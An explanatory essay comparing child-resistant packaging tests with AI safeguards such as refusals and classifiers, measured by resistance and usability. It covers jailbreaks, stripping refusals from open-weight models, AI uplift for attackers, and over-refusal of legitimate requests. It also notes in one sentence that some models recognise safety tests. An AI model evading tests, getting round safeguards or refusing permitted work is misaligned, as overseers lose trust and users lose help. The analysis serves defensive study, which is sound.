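# Safeguards that rely on the user being less capable, and how they erode

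## What a capability-gap safeguard is, and how to recognise one

A child-resistant cap is a bottle closure that most adults can open and most small children cannot. The common push-and-turn design requires the user to press down and twist at the same time, and anyone who can do that can get the contents. The cap has no lock or key, so a parent's only advantages over a three-year-old are stronger hands and a better understanding of how to use them.

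Many other safeguards also rely on a capability gap, and each would stop working if the people or programs it excludes became as capable as those it admits. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle on a web form meant to tell people from automated programs, keeps programs out as long as people are better at the puzzle. An AI model's refusal to explain how to make a weapon stops people who don't know how to phrase the request so that the model complies. A take-home exam separates students who know the subject from students who don't, provided the second group has no other way to produce good answers.

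Capability-gap safeguards are popular because nobody has to issue credentials or check identities, and a stranger can use the product at first sight. But their strength depends on what their users can do, which the manufacturer does not control. A child-resistant cap could stay the same for thirty years and still become less effective if children got better at opening it.

### What the 1970 Act requires

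The *Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970* governs such caps in the United States. It took effect on 30 December 1970, and its stated purpose is to protect children from serious injury or illness from household substances. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which has administered the Act since 1973, may require "special packaging" for a substance if it finds that the hazard to children is serious enough and that the packaging is feasible and suitable. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* defines special packaging as "significantly difficult" for children under five to open within a reasonable time and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The definition allows for some children opening it anyway. The CPSC may not prescribe a particular design, so a manufacturer can use any mechanism that adults can open and enough young children cannot.

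At a hearing in June 1970, Glen Wegner, an official of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, gave two reasons for making closures "difficult" rather than impossible for children to open, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Child-Resistant Packaging of Household Substances* (1970). If a closure is too much trouble, people leave it open or move the contents to another container, usually one without a proper label. And some unusually dexterous, strong or ingenious children will open an otherwise effective closure, so a standard may have to accept "certain levels of failure". Both problems arise because the cap has no key, so whatever makes it harder for a child to open tends to make it harder for an adult too. Many older people would be unable to open a cap that no child could open.

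Congress accepted an imperfect safeguard because the alternatives had been less effective. Hazardous household products had needed warning labels since 1960, and there had been a national Poison Prevention Week since 1961, yet Wegner could cite 325 child deaths from accidental poisoning in 1967. In 1969 poison control centres reported over 76,000 cases of children under five swallowing drugs or household products.

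Packaging did better in two trials described in the CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005), a guide for health professionals. In Essex County, Ontario, ten years of vigorous public education had achieved little before doctors and pharmacists switched all prescription tablets and capsules to child-resistant containers, and poisonings fell sharply. Around Fort Lewis in Washington State, where pharmacies dispensed prescriptions under push-and-turn caps, there were 27 ingestions instead of the expected 210. The 210 is a projection, but it would have to be far too high to account for a nearly eightfold difference. *Poison Prevention Packaging* (1976), a retrospective on the Act's first years, explains that earlier programmes had taught adults to take precautions, while the new one limited the child's ability to get into the package.

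Even so, a cap mostly delays a child. Utah Poison Control Center's *Child Resistant, Not Child Proof* (2022) says the benefit is a couple of extra minutes to catch the child in the act, and warns that most children can open the lid given enough time.

### Terms

The *excluded party* is whoever a safeguard has to stop, such as a small child, a bot or a person seeking harmful help. The *intended user* is whoever it has to let through. *Resistance* is the share of the excluded party that fails to get past the safeguard, and *usability* is the share of intended users who get through, both measured under stated test conditions. An American child-resistant cap must reach 80% resistance over ten minutes and 90% usability, according to the CPSC's summary.

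A figure for how well a safeguard resists applies only to the conditions it was measured under. The same rules require 85% resistance over the first five minutes, but if the Utah centre is right about what children can do given enough time, the figure for a whole afternoon would be below half. Figures for AI safeguards also depend on the conditions. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That result does not give the rate for one attempt or for a thousand.

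The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the party a safeguard is meant to exclude and the intended user. If the safeguard is an AI system, the gap is between the attacker and that system. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) measures the second kind of gap by converting both models' benchmark scores to log-odds and taking the difference. The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the score as a proportion.

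A *hard barrier* works however capable the excluded party is, because that party lacks something other than skill, such as a key or the material itself. For example, aspirin manufacturers agreed at a 1966 conference to put no more than 36 children's tablets in a bottle, a quantity that experts generally considered not highly toxic. Even a child who gets the cap off can't take more than that from one bottle.

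A few terms apply only to AI. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block, and a *universal jailbreak* works on most requests in a domain, such as biology or explosives. The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets real help. A *classifier* is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes those it flags. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, so anyone who has it can retrain it and remove its safeguards.

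### The recognition test

A safeguard relies on a capability gap if it would stop working if the excluded party were as capable as the intended user.

| Safeguard | Excluded party | What keeps that party out | Holds at equal ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant cap | Children under five | They cannot work the mechanism in time | No |
| CAPTCHA | Bots | They solve the puzzle worse than people do | No |
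| Refusal that clever wording defeats | People seeking harmful help | They do not know the wording | No |
| Take-home exam | Students who have not learned the subject | They cannot produce good answers | No |
| Encryption key | Anyone without the key | They do not have the key | Yes |
| Withheld model | Everyone outside the developer's chosen circle | They have no access to the model | Yes, for that model |

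The cap and the CAPTCHA are easy to classify, but the refusal is harder because legitimate and malicious users may be equally capable. A toxicologist and a poisoner may hold the same degree and differ only in purpose. But a model has little to go on except the text of the conversation, and a skilled attacker can make a harmful request look innocent. The relevant gap is therefore between the attacker and the system, and the test is whether the refusal would hold against someone as good at disguising requests as the system is at seeing through disguises. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* supports this view. For sufficiently capable targets, it attributes jailbreak success mainly to the difference between the attacker's ability to elicit harmful answers and the target's ability to withhold them.

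The exam is unusual in a different way, because it is meant to measure ability. It still works when a student catches up on the reading and passes, but it fails when a student hands in a model's answers, because those show the model's ability rather than the student's.

As that oddity suggests, in every row marked "No" ability stands in for another property that the designer cares about but cannot easily check. The designer of a child-resistant package worries that a four-year-old doesn't understand what the tablets do. Children develop that understanding at about the same age as the dexterity to open the package, so a test of dexterity serves as a test of understanding. The test can also exclude people who have the judgement, such as an adult with arthritis whose grip is too weak. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Poison Prevention Packaging* (1973) deals with this by letting manufacturers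 sell many products in one size of ordinary package, labelled as being for households without young children.

An encryption key needs no such substitute. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines encryption as turning information into a form that only someone with the correct key can read. An eavesdropper as clever as the recipient still can't read the message without the key, provided that nobody can guess the key and the software has no security flaws. A four-digit code with unlimited attempts is technically a key, but anyone patient enough can guess it, so the recognition question should be applied to the safeguard as installed, not to what it is called.

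Safety tests that rely on a model not recognising them are also capability-gap safeguards, because they stop being informative once the model can tell a test from ordinary use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can do this.

### Mixed cases

Real safeguards often combine the two kinds, and some change from one to the other. The clearest example is a withheld model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong computer-security skills. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not plan to make it generally available and would give it first to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers. This was a hard barrier for everyone else, because clever wording can't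 get an answer from a model the user has no access to.

A few weeks later, according to *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a briefing from the consultancy Forrester, the model was released in two versions. Forrester describes Fable 5 as the same model with guardrails, while Mythos 5 has some of the guardrails lifted for approved defenders. Members of the public, who had no access in April, could now use the version with guardrails. Access to Mythos 5 is still restricted, and that restriction is as strong as the checks on the people who apply.

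Withholding a model works as a safeguard only for a limited time, even if the developer never gives outsiders access to it. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, outsiders can download something about as good as the withheld model within a year. If the safeguard's purpose was to keep the capability out of circulation, it has then failed, even though no one breached it.

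Refusals trained into an open-weight model are mixed in another way. The user already has the weights, so the refusals stop only people who cannot retrain the model or do not bother to. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider that a low bar and argue that such protections fail against anyone who controls the model, but they have capable attackers in mind. A casual user may well lack the skill, but one skilled person can close the gap for everyone by retraining the model once and sharing the result. Child-resistant caps do not have this weakness, because a young child who learns to open one cannot spread the trick online to other children.

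Secrecy is also a partial substitute for a key, because attackers who don't know about a safeguard lack information as well as skill. In a statement that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it had been wrong to make certain safeguards invisible to users. It added that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved its classifiers. Hiding a safeguard is still much weaker protection than an encryption key, because an attacker can find out by trial and error that a filter exists.

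Developers who know that single safeguards fail stack several of them, a strategy called defence-in-depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards. Two layers are independent when the skill that defeats one does not help against the other. A cap on a bottle of 36 aspirins provides two independent layers, because the dexterity needed to open the cap does not increase the number of tablets inside. A trained refusal backed by a classifier may be two independent layers or only partly independent ones, depending on whether an attacker who can talk the model out of refusing can also talk their way past the classifier.

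### Friction and hard barriers

Many defences in computer security can be beaten, but only through so many tedious steps that few people would bother. Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models, run at large scale, get through such steps quickly. They expect that defences whose value comes mainly from "friction rather than hard barriers" may become considerably weaker against attackers who have a model's help, while hard barriers remain important. One of their examples of a hard barrier is placing an operating system's code at random locations in memory, so that an attacker doesn't know where it is.

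The authors work for the company that built the model, and they say only that such defences "may" weaken and "might" need re-examination. But the reasoning does not depend much on this particular model. Friction deters attackers by making an attack slow and tedious. Software can keep at slow, tedious work for a long time, so friction deters less as models get cheaper and better.

Friction is therefore a capability-gap safeguard that relies on users lacking endurance more than cleverness. The child-resistant cap also relies a good deal on friction, since it adds a couple of minutes of delay. AI refusals do too, and their friction can be measured in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) scores models by how much an attacker can expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, with separate scores for chemistry, biology, explosives and other domains. This is a sensible measure of friction,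 but it would make no sense for a hard barrier, which an attacker can't get past by spending more on cleverly worded requests.

### Two ways in which a gap closes

AI progress can close a capability gap by two routes, and a person testing a safeguard needs to know which one applies.

The excluded party on the first route is a model. A CAPTCHA, for example, is meant to keep out software, which keeps improving. Similarly, in automated jailbreaking, one model writes attacks on another. Testing these safeguards is fairly direct, because the tester can run the best available model against them.

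On the second route, the excluded party is a person who is no more skilled than before but has a model to help. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training got expert-grade results by giving Mythos Preview a task in the evening and reading its work the next morning. This improvement is called *uplift*, meaning how much better people do a task with a model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Measuring it takes human participants, so it is slower and more expensive than running one program against another.

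Zhuo and colleagues think this second route undermines an assumption that computer security has relied on for over a decade, that skilled attackers are scarce. Sophisticated attacks used to take expert labour, so attackers saved them for valuable targets or used crude automated methods instead. Owners of unimportant systems could count on attackers not putting much effort into them, which was a capability-gap safeguard even though nobody had designed it. AI agents make sophisticated attacks cheap. The agents don't need to be brilliant, because an attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no additional cost makes money even at a low success rate. Attackers can also increasingly buy the skills they lack. AAP mentions underground marketplaces that sell them ready-made AI tools.

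When the safeguard is an AI system, progress improves it as well as the party it excludes, and the gap between them can widen. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* predicts that human testers will get worse at jailbreaking models once the models surpass human ability. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition. Fixed safeguards, such as a cap or an exam paper, stay the same while the people and programs trying to get past them improve, which is a reason to worry about these safeguards first.

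### Why one packaging test lasts for decades

The comparison with packaging fails here because each generation of four-year-olds is about as able as the last. When the CPSC adopted its test methods in the early 1970s, it set a limit of 20% on the share of children who could open a package in ten minutes, and that limit has not changed. Under the CPSC's guidance, a manufacturer does not have to test again if the package on sale still matches the one tested. The agency recommends a new test after a change in the material, the manufacturing process, the contents or the combination of cap and bottle, and also when complaints or incident reports come in. It does not tell manufacturers to check whether children have become more skilful, and it has no reason to.

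Model capabilities are not stable in this way. Carlini and colleagues recall that only a month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview was good at both, although Anthropic had not specifically trained it to be. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The model that closes the gap may therefore be one built for ordinary office work, so someone responsible for a safeguard cannot rely on getting advance notice by watching for products aimed at defeating it. A test result from the previous spring no longer describes what the excluded party can do.

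## Measuring resistance: the child test for packaging

The test in section 1700.20 of Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives manufacturers a measurable version of the 1970 Act's phrase "significantly difficult". Testers give a set number of children ten minutes to open the package and record how many succeed. A joint committee of government and industry devised the original procedure and the Food and Drug Administration then modified it, according to *Protocol for the Evaluation of Poison Prevention Packaging* (1976). The present version dates mostly from a 1995 revision.

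### Who takes the test

Children take the test in panels of 50, and a package may need up to four panels. The CPSC requires children aged 42 to 51 months, or about three and a half to four and a quarter years. In each panel, 15 are 42 to 44 months old, 20 are 45 to 48 months and 15 are 49 to 51 months. The split between boys and girls must be eight to seven in the bands of 15 and no wider than eleven to nine in the band of 20. Children with an obvious disability, or an illness that would interfere with the test, do not take part.

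No more than 20% of the children in a panel may come from one site, and no tester may test more than 30% of them. A panel therefore needs at least five sites and four testers. If one tester is unusually encouraging, or the children at one nursery school have already practiced on a similar cap, only part of the result is affected. The Consumer Product Safety Commission introduced these limits in its 1995 rule, *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances*, with the stated aim of making results more consistent.

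Some commenters on the 1995 rule wanted to test packages only on two-year-olds. Children of that age accounted for almost half of poisoning incidents, and packages that only had to keep them out could be easier for older adults to open. The agency refused because the Act protects every child under five. It added that the panel already leaves out children aged 52 to 59 months, the most capable of those the Act covers. A package with 80% resistance in the test will therefore probably be less resistant to a child who is nearly five.

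### Ten minutes with a package

Before the test, an adult opens and closes each reclosable package out of the children's sight. Machines tighten the caps at the factory, and manufacturers asked for a specified tightness in the test too. The Consumer Product Safety Commission refused because a child at home usually finds a bottle that a person has closed. *Poison Prevention Packaging Act Testing Issues* (Smith and Barone, 2005), written by two members of the Commission's staff, advises giving children the package in its easiest-to-open condition and adults the same package in its hardest-to-open condition. For example, if opening and closing a cap loosens it, the children should get a worn one.

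The children work in pairs in a place they know, normally their own nursery school. The tester gives each child an identical package and says, "Please try to open this for me." The tester must not present the task as a game or a race, or offer a reward. The children may talk, watch each other, get down on the floor, and bang or pry at their packages, but they may not try to open each other's. If a child gets bored and stops, the tester gently encourages the child to try again. A child who refuses altogether normally stays in the results, presumably counted as not having opened the package, so a few refusals would make the package look slightly more child-resistant than it is.

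If either child has not opened the package after five minutes, the tester opens a demonstration package once, at normal speed and about two feet away, without explaining the movement. If one or both children have not yet used their teeth, the tester tells them that they can. The children then get another five minutes. Children often use their teeth on packages at home but may be too shy to do so in front of a stranger, and the test is meant to reflect what happens at home. At the end, the tester tells them not to put such things in their mouths again.

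Manufacturers complained about the order of these steps, saying that children who had just heard about using their teeth put the package straight into their mouths instead of copying the demonstration. The agency acknowledged the concern but kept the order, partly because changing it might make new results differ from those of the previous twenty years. Long-running tests are hard to improve for this reason, even when an improvement is fairly obvious.

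### Pass marks and the sequential table

A package must resist opening by at least 85% of children for five minutes and at least 80% for ten. In a test with 200 children, this means that at most 30 may open it before the demonstration and at most 40 in total. Any method of opening counts, including biting through the plastic.

Until the 1995 revision, every test used all 200 children. The current test starts with 50 and adds another 50 only if the result is unclear. The CPSC sets these limits, with openings added up across panels:

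| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Continue | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0–3 | 4–10 | 11 or more | 0–5 | 6–14 | 15 or more |
| 100 | 4–10 | 11–18 | 19 or more | 6–15 | 16–24 | 25 or more |
| 150 | 11–18 | 19–25 | 26 or more | 16–25 | 26–34 | 35 or more |
| 200 | 19–30 | – | 31 or more | 26–40 | – | 41 or more |

Suppose nine of the first 50 children open a bottle within ten minutes. That is 18%, under the 20% limit, but the table still requires a second panel. Eight more children open it, making 17 out of 100, so testing continues. Seven children in the third panel open it, and the total of 24 out of 150 is a pass on the ten-minute count. The bottle also has to pass on the five-minute count. Smith and Barone call needing extra panels "perfectly acceptable" so long as the package passes by the 200th child.

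The pass limit rises from 10% of the children after one panel to 15%, then to about 17% and finally to 20%. The fail limit falls from 30% to just over 20%. When few children have been tested, the result must be well below 20% to pass or well above it to fail, but it can be closer to 20% as more children are tested.

### Blister packs and other unit packs

A child who breaks into a blister pack may get one tablet rather than a whole bottle's worth. For such unit packs, the test therefore counts a child as a failure only if the child gets into a certain number of units. The CPSC sets that threshold at the number that could seriously injure or sicken a 25-pound child, or more than eight, whichever is lower. Unit packs have to meet only the 80% mark over ten minutes.

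The number of units that could do serious harm is unofficially called F. If one tablet of a drug could do serious harm, F is 1. Smith and Barone (2005), in *Poison Prevention Packaging Act Unit Packaging*, give an example with 50 children, of whom 18 get no tablets out, 19 get one, eight get two and five get three. If F is 1, 32 children have reached a harmful amount and the pack fails. If F is 2, 13 have, and testing continues. If F is 3, only five have, and the pack passes.

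The same package tested with the same children can therefore fail, pass or remain undecided, depending on what is inside. Smith and Barone recommend reporting how many units each child reached, since a manufacturer who saw only "pass at F=3" would not know whether the pack could hold something more toxic. That advice would suit any test where partly breaching a safeguard does some of the harm.

Packaging Strategies' *Revisiting the Poison Prevention Packaging Act* objects that the eight-unit limit is arbitrary and that bottles get no such allowance. The number was somewhat improvised. Regulators raised it from five to eight in 1973 because five proved too restrictive for the packaging industry, although the harmful amount of many products was still uncertain. But the allowance seems reasonable, because a blister pack, unlike an opened bottle, slows access to each further tablet. The toxicity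 rule also keeps the allowance from applying to the most dangerous drugs. That exclusion is necessary because 80–90% of children got at least one unit in tests of ordinary unit packs, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission heard evidence that a single tablet of certain medicines had put children in a coma.

### What 50 children can establish

A panel is a sample, and a package can do better or worse with 50 particular children than it would with all children of that age. If a share p of all such children could open it, the chance that exactly k out of n tested children do so is

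C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k children from n. Adding up the chances for zero to five openings gives the probability that the first panel passes the package outright on the ten-minute count. The results for three packages are:

| Share of all children who could open it | First panel passes it | Second panel needed | First panel fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
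| 10% | 61.6% | 38.4% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 89.1% | 6.1% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 44.6% | 55.3% |

The middle row shows the borderline package. Testing fifty children produces a pass or a fail for it only about one time in nine, and the two results are roughly equally likely. The first pass limit is as low as five because a limit of six would let the borderline package pass outright 10% of the time instead of 5%. The strict limit also means that a clearly good package, which only one child in ten can open, has to go to a second panel more than a third of the time.

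Over all four panels, the good package passes more than 99.9% of the time and the 30% package passes well under 1% of the time. The borderline package passes about 54% of the time, again counting only the ten-minute limits. So the test separates 10% from 30% well, but at 20% the result is close to a coin toss. Testing more children would improve precision only slowly. The standard error of the measured share, which is its typical distance from the true one, is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the borderline package, that is 5.7 percentage points with 50 children and 2.8 with 200. Reducing it to half a percentage point would take 6,400 children.

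*Child-resistant packaging* (1989), the first edition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard, uses a chart that testers update after each child. For the first five minutes, the test is designed for a 5% risk of rejecting a package that 10% of children could open and a 5% risk of accepting one that 20% could open. Testers can stop after any child, so good packages pass quickly. *Protecting the consumer with child resistant packaging standards*, from the British standards body BSI, puts the usual number at 30 to 60 children. American manufacturers can't use this method for certification because the CPSC doesn't accept alternative tests, apart from a temporary exception during the pandemic.

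The real uncertainty is probably larger than these calculations suggest, because the formula assumes that each child's result is independent of the others. The children sit in pairs and may watch each other, so when one works out how to open the package, the other can copy. Testing 50 children in 25 pairs may therefore provide less information than testing 50 children alone.

The other problem is that a manufacturer can repeat the test. Anyone may run it, and the CPSC does not approve packages before they go on sale. A manufacturer that tested a borderline design twice and kept the better result would have about a 79% chance of passing, up from 54% with a single test. Someone reading any test report, not just one for a cap, should ask how many other tests were run.

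### Four choices that carry over

Four features of the child test would suit a test of any safeguard that relies on the user being less capable: a specified population, a time limit, a second trial after the testers have demonstrated the method, and a maximum failure rate set in advance.

Naming the population makes a result specific enough for another laboratory to check. "80% of children aged 42 to 51 months did not open it" can be checked, whereas "children can't open it" is too vague. The age band also shows which children the result leaves out, such as those approaching five. For a safeguard against software, the equivalent of an age band is a particular model with particular tools.

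The time limit also matters, because resistance falls as people keep trying. Ten minutes is reasonable for a small child with a bottle, who will often get bored or caught. Minutes are a poor measure of a program's effort, so a limit on attempts or money would be better.

The second trial separates children who do not know the trick from those who know it but cannot perform it. The first five minutes test knowledge and ability together, and the demonstration then supplies much of the missing knowledge. If a package keeps out 95% of children before the demonstration but only 50% after it, the children's ignorance was its main protection, and it would fail. Including the demonstration is fair for a cap, since children see adults open bottles all the time. It is even more important for safeguards on the internet, where a working method can reach every attacker within hours, so the figure after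 the demonstration is the one to plan around.

The regulation sets the tolerated failure rate and the numbers in the sequential table before testing begins, so a tester who sees 23% of children succeed cannot then decide that 23% is close enough. The Consumer Product Safety Commission also refused when commenters asked it to shorten the test or loosen the pass marks for unit packs, pointing out that the test already had a "liberal 20% failure rate."

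### Why one failure in five is tolerable for a cap

A failure rate as high as 20 percent is tolerable in packaging that keeps poison away from children partly because the cap is seldom the only protection. ISO's *Child-resistant packaging* (2015) describes such packaging as a last defence for when other barriers have failed, and leaves overall responsibility with parents and other adults. Suppose, for illustration, that those other barriers keep a child away from the bottle nine times out of ten. If the cap then stops four children out of five, one dangerous occasion in fifty ends with an open bottle. Even a mediocre last barrier can therefore be well worth having.

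The number of tries matters at least as much. The 20% in the packaging test is a share of children, each given ten minutes. A household has only a few small children, and a child who can't work the cap one day will probably fail the next day for the same reason. Children do improve, and a bottle may sit in a cupboard for months, so the protection weakens with time, but it doesn't fail after a dozen attempts.

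A program attacking an online safeguard can vary its attempts and needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 20%, the chance is 89% for ten attempts and 99.999% for fifty. To keep the overall chance at 20% across 1,000 attempts, the safeguard must let through no more than about one attempt in 4,500. For a million attempts, the limit is about one in 4.5 million, a rate far too low for a test with 200 trials to confirm.

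Real attempts are not fully independent. A filter that blocks a request because of its subject may also block every rewording, in which case the formula overestimates the risk. But an attacker who learns from each refusal improves over time, and then the formula underestimates it. The safest course is to test with as many attempts as a real attacker would get, or to reduce the number the attacker gets. A limit on attempts can make even a weak safeguard useful, as long as the attacker cannot open another account and start again. For example, someone guessing a four-digit code at random has only a 0.03% chance of success in three attempts.

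## Measuring usability: the adult test, and what AI safeguards cost legitimate users

A bottle with its cap glued on would pass the child test, so American manufacturers also have to test whether adults can open the package and close it again.

The panel is 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each has five minutes to open and reclose the package, then one minute to open and properly reclose a second one like it. The package passes if at least 90 people manage both. The five minutes give people time to work out an unfamiliar mechanism, and the one minute is closer to how long people are willing to spend opening a pill bottle. Testers don't mention the time limits because the Consumer Product Safety Commission thought they might make people anxious.

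The adult test includes reclosing the package because a child can easily open a cap that an adult has left half shut. If the design makes it impossible to see whether the cap is properly on, testers can give the packages that the adults closed to children. If more than 20% of the children open them, each additional child who does counts as one adult failure.

### Who sits on the adult panel

Half of the 100 panel members are aged 60 to 70, a quarter are 55 to 59 and a quarter are 50 to 54. Seventy are women. The Commission kept that ratio because women still did most of the child care, and because they have less strength on average, which tilts the panel towards people likely to struggle.

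The adult test excludes people with an obvious disability. Anyone who fails to open the child-resistant package in the first five minutes then tries two ordinary packages, one with a snap cap and one with a screw cap, for a minute each. A person who can't open the ordinary packages leaves the panel, since the child-resistant mechanism was probably not the problem.

Adults who give up during the test still count in the results. One commenter wanted to exclude anyone who stopped trying within two minutes, but the Commission refused because such people would probably give up at home too and so be the most likely to misuse the cap. The Commission also worried that testing repeatedly at the same club would gradually skew the panel toward people who are good at opening caps, since those who have failed once may not volunteer again. Testers may therefore give each person at most two packages per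 sitting, and the Commission advises against visiting the same group more than three or four times a year.

Unlike the child test, the adult test has only one round. If exactly 90% of people in this age range could use a package, it would pass about 58% of the time. The pass rate would be about 99% for a package that 95% could use, and about 10% for one that 85% could use. The Commission's staff had designed a version that continued testing, up to 400 adults, when the result was close. The Commission dropped it to spare manufacturers the cost, reasoning that the worst caps would fail anyway.

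### What the younger panel missed

Before the 1995 revision, the 100 adults were aged 18 to 45 and had a single period of five minutes. The pass mark was already 90%. In the 1980s the Commission had tested caps on people up to the age of 75, and these were the results for the two hardest:

| Age of panel | Hardest cap | Second hardest cap |
|---|---|---|
| 18–45 | 95.3% | 92.5% |
| 51–70 | 79.8% | 76.8% |
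| 61–75 | 76.3% | 76.0% |

Both caps comfortably met the legal standard, but each was too hard for about a fifth or more of the older people to open. As many as 44% of 61- to 75-year-olds couldn't open some caps that passed the old test.

The old test's second weakness was that it only checked whether adults could open a package at all, while the 1970 Act requires packaging that is "not difficult" for normal adults. When the Commission asked 800 people aged 18 to 45 about typical child-resistant packages, between 22% and 64% called them difficult to use, depending on the type. The Commission considered asking panel members for their opinion as part of the test, but its staff thought this would make results less objective and more variable, so it used an older panel instead. If 90% of people in their fifties and sixties can open a cap within a minute, few thirty-year-olds will find it hard.

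Caps that were difficult to use were a safety problem because, as Wegner had told Congress in 1970, people leave them off. The Commission could not say how many poisonings the change would prevent, and the law did not require it to.

### Industry's objections

The revision took twelve years from the first notice in 1983. The original proposal was for a panel aged 60 to 75. In 1994 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that people aged 71 to 75 did significantly worse than those in their sixties, and manufacturers wanted that group excluded. The final age range of 50 to 70 was a concession, but apparently a small one, since every package in the 1980s data either passed with both of the two older groups or failed with both.

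Some companies argued that older people are not "normal adults", since the Act separately allows plain packaging for the elderly and handicapped. The Commission replied that the Senate committee behind the Act had defined normal adults as "the broad range of the adult population" without handicaps that hinder them. As a compromise, one commenter suggested including older people but first removing those who can't open the package under test, which would give every package a score of 100%.

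A more serious worry was that caps easier for older people to open would also be easier for children. The Commission had tested newer designs on both groups. Between 95% and 99% of people aged 60 to 75 could use the reclosable ones, and 97% to 100% of children could not open them, which matched the best of the older caps. A commenter submitted graphs that seemed to show a trade-off for five packages but did not include the raw data, and two of those packages scored at least 96% on both tests.

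It is worth losing a percentage point or two of child resistance to get more caps properly closed. The Commission put the resistance of an ordinary or misused package below 9%, against at least 80% for one that passes. Opponents calculated that with 3.2 billion child-resistant packages made each year, every percentage point of lost resistance would mean 32 million more failures, but this assumes that people always used the old caps correctly.

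Others trusted the market to produce easier caps by itself. In more than twenty years, companies had barely started to do so, partly because any company that invested in a better cap would have to compete with established, cheaper ones.

The Commission kept the old test, with younger adults, for metal cans and aerosols because it had no data showing that any such package on sale could pass the new one. The usability standard for those products is still the one the Commission had found inadequate.

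### The plain cap on request

Some people can't open even a good child-resistant cap, and the law has two exceptions for them. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription in an ordinary container if the prescriber directs it or the customer asks. For products sold without a prescription, the manufacturer may sell one size in an ordinary package only if it also sells a popular size with a child-resistant cap. If a company neglects the child-resistant sizes, the Commission can withdraw this second exception after a hearing.

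The House of Representatives wanted to require child-resistant caps on only one size of each product and exempt the others, because three-quarters of households had no child between one and five. The Senate pointed out that children also swallow things in other people's homes, and its version became law.

Neither exception requires proof of need, so a customer who simply dislikes the cap can get the same plain one as a customer with arthritis. Each use of an exception removes all of the protection, so it is better to have a cap that few people need to avoid.

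### Separating the two groups

A stiffer spring in a cap raises child resistance but lowers usability, so a high resistance figure alone is not evidence of a good design. A cap that jammed at random 95% of the time would keep out 95% of children, but also 95% of adults.

A good cap relies on something that nearly all adults have and nearly all small children lack. Strength is a poor choice, since people lose it with age. The Commission described one aerosol can with its button at the bottom of a narrow recess that an adult's finger can reach but a child's can't. On another, the cap unscrews only if the user keeps a loose ring around the can from turning. The first design relies on finger length and the second on understanding. The Commission didn't know whether either had gone through the tests, but designs like these could at least raise one pass rate without lowering the other.

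AI classifiers involve the same trade-off. A classifier scores each exchange and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more legitimate requests, such as homework questions. To block more attacks and fewer legitimate requests, the developer needs a classifier that is better at telling them apart.

### False refusals in ordinary traffic

For an AI safeguard, the equivalent of the adult test is a count of false refusals, which are refusals of requests it was not meant to stop. Developers usually start from a sample of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes classifiers meant to block help with dangerous weapons. On 5,000 conversations from the company's chatbot, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 conversations, so the true figure could plausibly be from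 0.2 to 0.6 points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system flagged 0.05% of a month's requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and presents this as a large improvement on 0.38%. But the older design, as rebuilt for the same paper, refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so most of the fall seems to have come from something other than the new design.

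Their procedure is worth copying. In their main comparisons, they set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before comparing how well the classifiers resisted attack. Without that step, a developer could make any system look more secure by having it refuse more. The newest system also has two stages. The first uses very little compute to check all traffic, and sends about 5.5% of it to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can flag far too much without annoying users, because the second checks flagged exchanges before the system refuses them.

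The 0.05% refusal rate includes any correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals should be slightly lower. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask a chatbot about viruses or toxins. If one group sends one in 2,000 requests, a system could refuse all of that group's requests and still have an overall refusal rate of 0.05%. Judging a classifier by its effect on all traffic is rather like testing child-resistant caps on people aged 18 to 45, which would miss the older people who have trouble opening them. Cunningham and colleagues mention that their low-compute check, used alone, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though they don't give a rate.

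### Claude Fable 5 and the benchmark questions

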